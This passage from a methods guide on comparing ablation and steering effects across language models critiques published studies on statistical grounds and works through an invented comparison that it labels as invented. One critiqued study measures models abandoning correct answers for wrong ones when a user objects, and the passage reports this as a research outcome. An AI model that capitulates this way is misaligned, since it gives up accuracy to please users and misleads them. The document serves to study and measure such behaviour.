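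| Amount along the concept's direction | 5 | 4 |
| Share removed by ablation | 5% | 20% |
| Fall in logit difference after ablation | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Fall per 1% removed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Length added by steering at 10% | 10 | 2 |

The models are equally sensitive to a change of a given relative size, but B loses four times as much when the direction is ablated because it carries relatively more of the concept. Dividing the ablation effect by the share removed would hide this difference. A steering experiment at matched strength compares the models' sensitivity, but can't show how much of the concept each model normally uses. A comparison of dependence should report the undivided ablation effect, with the share removed in the next column.

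### Does steering get stronger with model size?

The steering experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how a choice of units and settings can produce an apparent trend. They added a direction for a concept, such as Paris, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of related words such as "Eiffel" relative to words for a control concept, such as Tokyo. They tested for a trend only in the five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

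They first used a common method, which adds the direction at its raw length times a fixed coefficient and measures the effect by the probability of the target's first token. The effect grew with every increase in model size, which made larger models look easier to steer. But the same coefficient produced a displacement of 0.12 to 0.27 times the residual stream's length, depending on the model, so the relative displacement was more than twice as large in some models as in others. It didn't rise steadily with model size, so it can't by itself explain the steady rise in the effect.

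Wu and colleagues then set the strength as a share of the stream's length. They used some of their 24 concepts to choose the layer and strength, and measured the effect on the rest. The last row of the table gives the results when they instead fixed the layer at two thirds of the depth and added a vector of the same length as the activation.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
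| Average effect, settings chosen on other concepts | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Concepts that pass, settings chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Concepts that pass, fixed settings | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

A concept passes if its own direction favours its words, the control's direction does the opposite and random directions do neither. With fixed settings, steering seems to become much less effective in larger models. One reason is that too much strength can make steering worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, a strength of 0.2 moved a story to a Parisian street, while 0.35 made the model repeat "Parisian" over and over. Noise may also contribute, because Wu and colleagues seem to have used only eight concepts at that stage, so the difference between 25% and 50% would be only two concepts.

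With settings chosen on other concepts, steering worked at every model size. The effect rose by 0.31 with each doubling of model size, but the trend was not significant (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73).

To find out which choice caused the original rise, they tested raw and relative units, each with fixed and with held-out settings. None of the four combinations gave a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62) for raw units with fixed settings, and +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05) for relative units with held-out settings. They conclude that no single choice accounts for the rise, and that correcting any one of the units, the settings or the output measure removes it.

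The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. All four combinations used the new output measure, so the analysis shows only that changing the measure was enough to make the trend non-significant. It doesn't test whether correcting the units or the settings alone would do the same under the old measure. An interval from −0.02 to +0.62 only just includes zero, so even with the new measure, the trend may have become harder to detect rather than disappeared.

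The main result has a similar limit. The models range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, or about 4.5 doublings, so a slope of 0.73 per doubling would add 3.3 to the effect over that range, more than a quarter of the five-model average of 12.0. Wu and colleagues therefore report no *detectable* trend. They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

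Five models are too few to show how steering changes with size in general, and adding models would help more than adding concepts. The paper's interval for the slope comes from resampling concepts while keeping the same five models, so it leaves out differences between training runs. Those differences are large, with an effect of 17.2 in the 1.7B model and 6.9 in the 4B model. A straight line fitted to the five model averages has almost the same slope as the paper's estimate, 0.30, but an ordinary regression that treats the models as the sample gives an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3.

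### Testing the difference between two effects

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* compares ablation effects directly. A model answers a factual question, the user objects, and the researchers record whether the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. In each model, they fitted a direction that separates activations before a switch from activations before the model keeps its answer. They then removed that direction at every layer. The AUROC in the table measures how well the direction predicts switches on new questions, where 0.5 is chance.

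| | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the direction | 0.632 | 0.778 | 0.710 |
| Questions in the ablation test | 97 | 150 | 177 |
| Switches before ablation | 24.0% | 17.8% | 21.2% |
| Change after ablation, in points | −2.1 | −4.8 | +1.4 |
| 95% interval | −5.9 to +2.1 | −8.3 to −1.2 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Only Qwen-7B's interval excludes zero, but comparing the models requires an interval for the difference between their effects. If the estimates are independent, the half-width of that interval is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths of the two models' intervals. For the two Qwen models, this is √(3.55² + 4.0²), or about 5.3 points.

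| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B minus Qwen-1.5B | −2.7 | −8.0 to +2.6 |
| Qwen-7B minus Llama-8B | −6.2 | −11.1 to −1.3 |

The results don't establish greater dependence in Qwen-7B than in Qwen-1.5B, even though only Qwen-7B's effect is significant. Qwen-1.5B's interval includes −4.8, so its effect could be as large as Qwen-7B's. The paper uses Qwen-1.5B as a negative control, but its claim that ablation "moves nothing" there is too strong.

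The difference from Llama-8B is better supported, and its interval still excludes zero after a correction for two comparisons (−11.8 to −0.6). A paired analysis would be better than assuming independence, because the researchers drew on the same questions and wordings for every model. They could calculate the difference on questions that both models answered correctly and resample those questions. If the same questions tend to be hard for both models, the interval would probably be narrower.

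The paper also concludes that a direction's predictive quality indicates whether ablating it matters. Three models are weak evidence for this, because if exactly one result is significant, it has a one-in-three chance of belonging to the best direction even if quality is irrelevant. The estimated effects don't follow the order of quality either, since the least predictive direction had a larger effect than Llama's. Qwen-14B would have been a fourth case, but the researchers postponed that ablation to save money.

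Even the comparison between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B may involve different kinds of direction. Heads in a model's first layer have done too little processing to represent whether the model will give in to an objection, yet 57.1% of them in Qwen-7B and 21.9% in Llama-8B passed their own thresholds for distinguishing the two outcomes. The paper attributes part of this to wording, because switches and non-switches on the same question always followed different types of objection. Directions fitted by the same method may therefore have captured more about the user's wording in one model than in the other.

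### Numerical precision and what counts as a switch

Small differences between models can also come from running them at different numerical precisions. When the capitulation study replaced 32-bit arithmetic with either of two 16-bit formats, 11.6% or 10.4% of its outcome labels changed, although the model and prompts stayed the same. Some of these changes would cancel in an average, but the noise matters when the effect is 4.8 points. Wu and colleagues ran their largest models in 4-bit or 8-bit formats. Their check on Qwen3-32B gave average steering effects of 4.9 and 4.3 at two precisions, so an average can be fairly stable even if single answers change. Using the same precision for both models is still the simplest protection.

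The ablation software caused a problem in only one model family. Llama-8B fell into repetition loops in 13.3% of conversations, with or without the ablation, compared with under 1% in the study's ordinary software. Because the loops were equally common in both conditions, they don't bias the before-and-after comparison much, but the study tested the ablation on a model that wasn't behaving normally.

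The definition of a switch also matters, because a model under pressure can either give a wrong answer or withdraw its answer without giving another. The researchers compared emotional objections with plain ones using an odds ratio, which exceeds 1 if emotional objections do more damage.

| | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only wrong answers | 0.41 | 0.31 | 2.37 |
| Counting withdrawn answers too | 1.47 | 0.53 | 4.10 |

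Qwen-1.5B and Llama-8B appear to have opposite weaknesses when only wrong answers are counted, but the same weakness when withdrawn answers are included. Qwen-1.5B's result with withdrawals included (1.47) isn't significant, however. Depending on the model, 50% to 99% of apparent withdrawals were replies that didn't retract the answer, such as a model saying it has no friends when told that its friends disagreed.

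The evidence that ablation did more in Qwen-7B than in Llama-8B also depends on how the researcher codes withdrawn answers. Leaving out Llama-8B's withdrawn answers, instead of counting them as non-switches, changes its ablation effect from +1.4 to +0.4 points (−3.8 to +4.7). Qwen-7B withdrew so few answers, 2.0% before ablation and 1.5% after, that its estimate would barely move. The difference between the models then becomes about −5.2 points, with an interval from −10.7 to +0.3, which now includes zero.

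### Ten steps per model

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, make a stronger claim from less data. They study AI agents, which work through a task in steps and can call outside tools such as a search engine. For GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, they trained a probe to predict from dictionary latents whether the next step needs a tool. They then set the probe's top latents to zero and recorded how its prediction changed on ten steps per model.

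| Latents set to zero | Predictions that flipped | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, top 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS, top 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma, top 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.058 |
| Gemma, top 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

Tatsat and Shater infer that the signal is more concentrated in GPT-OSS and more spread out in Gemma. The flips are weak evidence for this, since a gap at least as large as 4 of 10 against 1 of 10 would arise by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.30). The changes in probability differ more clearly, but they give no intervals for those changes.

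The probes could produce the difference. GPT-OSS's probe had 200 latents and used lasso, which puts most of the weight on a few inputs. Gemma's had 2,000 and used elastic net, which tends to share weight among similar inputs. Removing the same percentage of latents from each probe reduces this mismatch, but the models still differ. Removing the top 5% changed the probability by 0.431 in GPT-OSS and 0.058 in Gemma, and removing the top 10% changed it by 0.384 and 0.146.

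The dictionaries differed too. Probes trained directly on the activations were almost equally accurate in the two models, at 81.8% for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma. Accuracy through the dictionaries fell to 75.3% for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, so Gemma's dictionary lost more of the signal.

The ablation also changed only the probe's input. Neither model ran with the latents removed, so the results can't show how either one decides to call a tool, as Tatsat and Shater acknowledge. To compare the models, they would need to remove the latents while each model chooses its next action, on several hundred steps. Both probes should use the same fitting method and the same number of latents.

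## A complete comparison worked through, and what to report

The comparison in this section and all the numbers in its tables are invented. A shop fine-tunes a 32-layer chat model on its customer-service messages to produce model A, and an airline fine-tunes the same chat model on its own messages to produce model B. Both models usually open replies to complaints with "Sorry" and replies to praise with "Thanks". A researcher knows of a direction in the original model that separates complaints from praise, called the complaint direction. Setting it to zero lowers the preference for "Sorry" by 0.9 logits in A and 2.7 in B. The researcher wants to know whether B depends on the direction more than A does.

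### The claim and what would refute it

The researcher first writes down the claim that, on complaints, B's preference for "Sorry" relies more than A's on the information that the complaint direction carries after layer 16. To test it, the researcher subtracts each model's random-control effect from its ablation effect, then subtracts A's result from B's. A 95% interval for this difference that is entirely above zero would support the claim. A 90% interval entirely below 0.2 logits, the smallest difference the researcher considers large enough to matter, would rule out a difference of that size or more in B's favor.

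Kousar and Zia set a margin of this kind, 0.10 percentage points of accuracy, after a pilot but before their main runs. They warn that a fixed margin is easier to meet in a model where every ablation does little damage. Writing predictions down early also makes failed ones visible. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* recorded six hypotheses before collecting data. One of them, that objections turn more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct at every model size, turned out to be false.

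Lin and Liu ask papers to number their assumptions and say what finding would count against each. This comparison has four:

1. The replacement value carries no information about the message.
2. The ablated models stay in states they normally reach.
3. Other components make up for the loss equally well in both models.
4. The logit difference captures the behaviour.

### Inputs, tokens and layers

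The test set has 25 complaints, about problems such as a broken parcel or a cancelled order, each worded in 8 ways. Both models receive the same 200 prompts. Each prompt has a paired version with a few words changed to turn the complaint into praise. The means are computed from another 1,000 messages, half complaints and half praise.

The researcher ablates the direction after layer 16, at the last token before the reply, and measures the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Thanks". The direction fitted in the original model has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the one fitted in A and 0.96 with the one fitted in B, so the researcher uses the original direction for both.

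The researcher fixes layer 16 and reports the most responsive layer of each model as extra information. For two fine-tunes of one original, a shared layer keeps the intervention in the same place. If the layers were chosen separately, differences between layers could be mistaken for differences between models. Published advice on the choice of layer conflicts. Wu and colleagues argue that no fixed layer is comparable across models and that researchers should choose one for each model on held-out data, which suits separately trained models.

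The means used for ablation must be computed on the kind of input being tested. When Kousar and Zia ran MambaVision on larger images, ablations did 0.23 points more damage than their shuffled controls. The difference disappeared when they reused the means from smaller images.

### The main replacement value and one check

Mean ablation is the main method because the claim is about information. For a direction v of length 1, the formula is

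h′ = h − (h·v − m)v

where m is the model's average activation along v. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how a model's own answers steer its later ones, uses this formula with an average over 100 general passages, leaving out the first token. Here, a balanced set of customer messages is a better reference, because its mean favours neither complaints nor praise. Each model gets its own m, which is 0.2 in A and 3.4 in B.

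*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) recommends varying the intervention instead of relying on a single one. Without a plan, a researcher could do this and then pick the most convenient result, so this comparison bases its claim on mean ablation and uses resample ablation only to check whether that claim is fragile.

Each table cell gives A's value and then B's. The intact logit differences are 4.0 for A and 5.0 for B. The last two rows use mean ablation and involve a later attention head found in the backup search below.

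| Ablation | Fall in logit difference | Length of the change | Fall from random controls | B minus A after subtracting controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.90, 2.70 | 1.8, 5.4 | 0.10, 0.35 | 1.55 (1.10 to 2.00) |
| Mean | 0.80, 1.00 | 1.6, 2.0 | 0.08, 0.12 | 0.16 (−0.09 to 0.41) |
| Resample | 0.83, 0.97 | 2.3, 2.8 | 0.11, 0.15 | 0.10 (−0.20 to 0.40) |
| Backup head alone | 0.10, 0.15 | 1.0, 1.1 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.13) |
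| Direction and backup head | 1.40, 1.45 | Both changes together | 0.14, 0.17 | 0.02 (−0.33 to 0.37) |

The raw gap between the models falls from 1.80 under zero ablation to 0.20 under mean ablation. The results from resampling agree with those from mean ablation, although resampling makes changes that are about 1.4 times as long. Kousar and Zia predicted that factor, √2, and found that resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of 12 blocks. Resampling does no extra damage here because the logit difference responds almost linearly, so draws that change it too much and draws that barely change it average out.

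### Activations and the graded series

The activations explain the large gap under zero ablation.

| Average activation along the direction | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Praise | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| Midpoint | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Dose of zero ablation on complaints | −0.125 | −1.7 |

In A, zero is close to the midpoint, so zero ablation roughly removes the signal. In B, zero lies beyond the normal value for praise, so zero ablation replaces the complaint signal with a praise signal 1.7 times as strong as normal. The length of the residual stream changes by less than 1% in both models, so normalisation can't explain the gap.

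Next, the researcher gives both models the same series of doses and records the fall in logit difference.

| Dose | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 1.60 | 2.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.01 | 2.70 |

At −1.7, the dose that zero ablation gives B, the fall is 2.15 in A and 2.70 in B, a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 3. The curves don't cross, so the choice of dose doesn't change which model has the larger effect.

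Real series are often less regular, like the responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured past a dose of −1, so a straight line between two tested doses does not reliably predict the responses beyond them.

### Random controls

For controls, the researcher takes 50 differences between activations on unrelated messages, removes the part of each along the complaint direction, and scales each so that ablating it changes the activation by the right length. Like the real ablation, each control subtracts something the activation contains.

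Matching only the number of directions would make the test too easy. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a learned direction held 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance in activations, while random directions held 0.049% to 0.259% on average. Removing a random direction therefore changes an activation much less. Nadaf matched the number of dimensions, whereas Wang and colleagues added latents in random order until the combined vector reached the target length. Matching the length is better for comparing effect sizes.

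One control is not enough. In Kousar and Zia's tests, ablating the first block of Swin-T seemed to do 1.65 points more damage than a single shuffled control, but the difference was 0.32 points with ten controls. Controls can also change how important a component seems. Kousar and Zia found that ablating one attention block in MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block, but shuffled changes of the same length lowered it by 1.29 points.

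In the invented case, subtracting the controls leaves effects of 0.72 in A and 0.88 in B under mean ablation. Loss on ordinary text rises by less than 0.01 in both models, which is further evidence against general damage.

### A backup in both models

The researcher uses conditional co-ablation to search for backups on separate prompts, with the same number of candidates in each model. Head 5 of layer 22 ranks first in both models. It can still read the complaint from earlier tokens when the direction is missing at the last token.

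Ablating the direction and the head together has an effect of 1.40 in A, which is 0.50 more than the sum of their single effects. In B, the joint effect is 1.45, which is 0.30 more than the sum. A therefore seems to recover more of the loss when only the direction is ablated. After subtracting controls, the joint effects are nearly equal, at 1.26 in A and 1.28 in B, so better recovery in A could account for most of the remaining gap, but the interval is too wide to establish this.

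A control for removing several components together can be too weak if it shuffles each component separately. In Kousar and Zia's experiment, removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T lowered performance by 20.58 points. Shuffling the blocks independently lowered it by 4.22 points, while using the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage, which kept their changes aligned, lowered it by 7.81.

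### Raw and normalised effects

Under mean ablation, both models lose 20% of their intact logit difference (0.80 of 4.0 for A and 1.00 of 5.0 for B). Comparing these percentages corrects too much for B's larger logit differences, because it treats them as 1.25 times A's. A line fitted to B's intact scores against A's, with one point per prompt, has a slope of 1.1 and an intercept of 0.6, so part of the gap between the models is a constant unrelated to the direction. Dividing B's control-subtracted effect by 1.1 gives 0.80, compared with A's 0.72.

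*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* recommends dividing the effect by the length of the change, which gives 0.5 logits per unit in both models. The models are equally sensitive to the direction, but the claim is about how much they depend on it, so we judge the claim by the undivided effect.

The ratio of the two control-subtracted effects is 1.2, with an interval of about 0.9 to 1.7. A's interval, 0.47 to 0.97, excludes zero, so it meets Nadaf's condition for reporting a ratio. *Written Once, Read Differently* fits a single slope through the origin across all its test pairs, which also avoids dividing by tiny effects on individual prompts.

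### Testing the difference between the models

To get the interval for the difference, the researcher first draws 25 complaints at random with replacement, keeping all 8 wordings of each and both models' results, then recalculates the main effects, the control effects and the difference. The researcher repeats both steps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences runs from −0.09 to 0.41.

The formula for the paired standard error in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) serves as a check. It divides the standard deviation of the per-question differences by √n. Averaging over wordings first gives one difference per complaint. These 25 differences have a standard deviation of 0.60, so the standard error is 0.60/√25 = 0.12.

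| How the researcher treats the data | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints as the unit, models paired | 0.12 | −0.09 to 0.41 |
| Complaints as the unit, pairing ignored | 0.19 | −0.23 to 0.55 |
| All 200 prompts as independent, models paired | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.27 |

The last row supports the claim only because it counts eight wordings of one complaint as eight separate pieces of evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, resamples whole clusters to prevent this error. Pairing helps here because the two models' effects on the same complaint are correlated at 0.6. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing that correlation along with the difference, its standard error and its interval.

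If the true difference were 0.16, the researcher would need about 110 complaints for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the differences for two wordings of the same complaint have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of wordings of each of the 25 complaints would lower the standard error only from 0.12 to 0.11.

### What the researcher can write

The strongest claim the data support is that, on these complaints, both models use the complaint direction to choose "Sorry", and zeroing it does three times as much damage in B, mainly because zero is far outside B's normal range.

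They do not allow these two:

- **"B depends on the direction three times as much as A."** Under mean ablation, the ratio is 1.2, and its interval excludes 3.
- **"A and B depend on the direction equally."** The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.37, so it includes advantages for B well above the 0.2 that the researcher set as important.

With one training run per company, the results also can't show that training on airline messages causes any difference. That would take several fine-tunes of each kind with different seeds.

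### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation has a much larger effect than mean ablation in one model | That model's average activation is far from zero | Calculate the doses and compare the models at equal ones |
| Random controls do almost as much damage | Any change at that place does harm | Use more controls of equal length, then ablate a group |
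| The effect is near zero, but the model seems to use the information | Other components carry it too | Fit a new probe after the ablation, then try a joint ablation |
| The effect is flat and then jumps as strength increases | The activation has crossed into another stable region | Compare full curves |
| Accuracy falls while the right answer's probability rises | The ablation has changed the model's confidence | Check the rank of the right answer |
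| A percentage exceeds 100% or varies wildly | The denominator is small, or zero has no special meaning | Check the denominator's interval and report raw effects |
| Only one model has a significant effect | The other estimate may just be noisy | Calculate an interval for the difference |
| Matching latents have different effects in two dictionaries | The measurements come from different tokens | Use the same tokens for both |

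Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can change a model's confidence but not the order of its outputs, so rank is a useful check on measures that depend on confidence. In MambaVision, Kousar and Zia found ablations that lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the correct class.

### A reporting list

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has no agreed standard for checking experiments, and warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The list below therefore covers what another laboratory would need to repeat the comparison, but completing it doesn't make the claim true.

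1. **Claim:** the exact sentence, the number that decides it, the result that would refute it, and the date of writing.
2. **Models:** the checkpoints, their shared origin if any, the number of training runs, the numerical precision and the software.
3. **Inputs:** every prompt, how the prompts group together, any filtering, and which ones the researcher used to choose the direction, layer or backup.
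4. **Intervention:** the formula, the place in the code, the layers and tokens, the reference set, and the replacement value in each model. Of five papers that ablate single latents, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* found only one that states the token.
5. **Activations:** the averages and spread in each model, the doses, and the lengths of the residual stream and of the change, leaving out the special token at the start of the text.
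6. **Controls:** how many, how the researcher chose them, which properties they share with the main ablation, and the spread of their effects.
7. **Backup:** the search method, the number of candidates in each model, and the single and joint effects.
8. **Effects:** the intact scores and raw effects for every replacement value and output measure, followed by any normalised versions.
9. **Difference:** the estimate, its paired interval, the correlation between the models and the number of independent groups of prompts. If the data also determined which components to ablate, the resampling should repeat that choice. When Méloux and colleagues resampled their data and searched for circuits again, the overlap between two circuits averaged only 56% of the connections found in either.
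10. **Files:** the code and the effect on every prompt in every condition, so that others can apply a different output measure or normalisation without rerunning the models.
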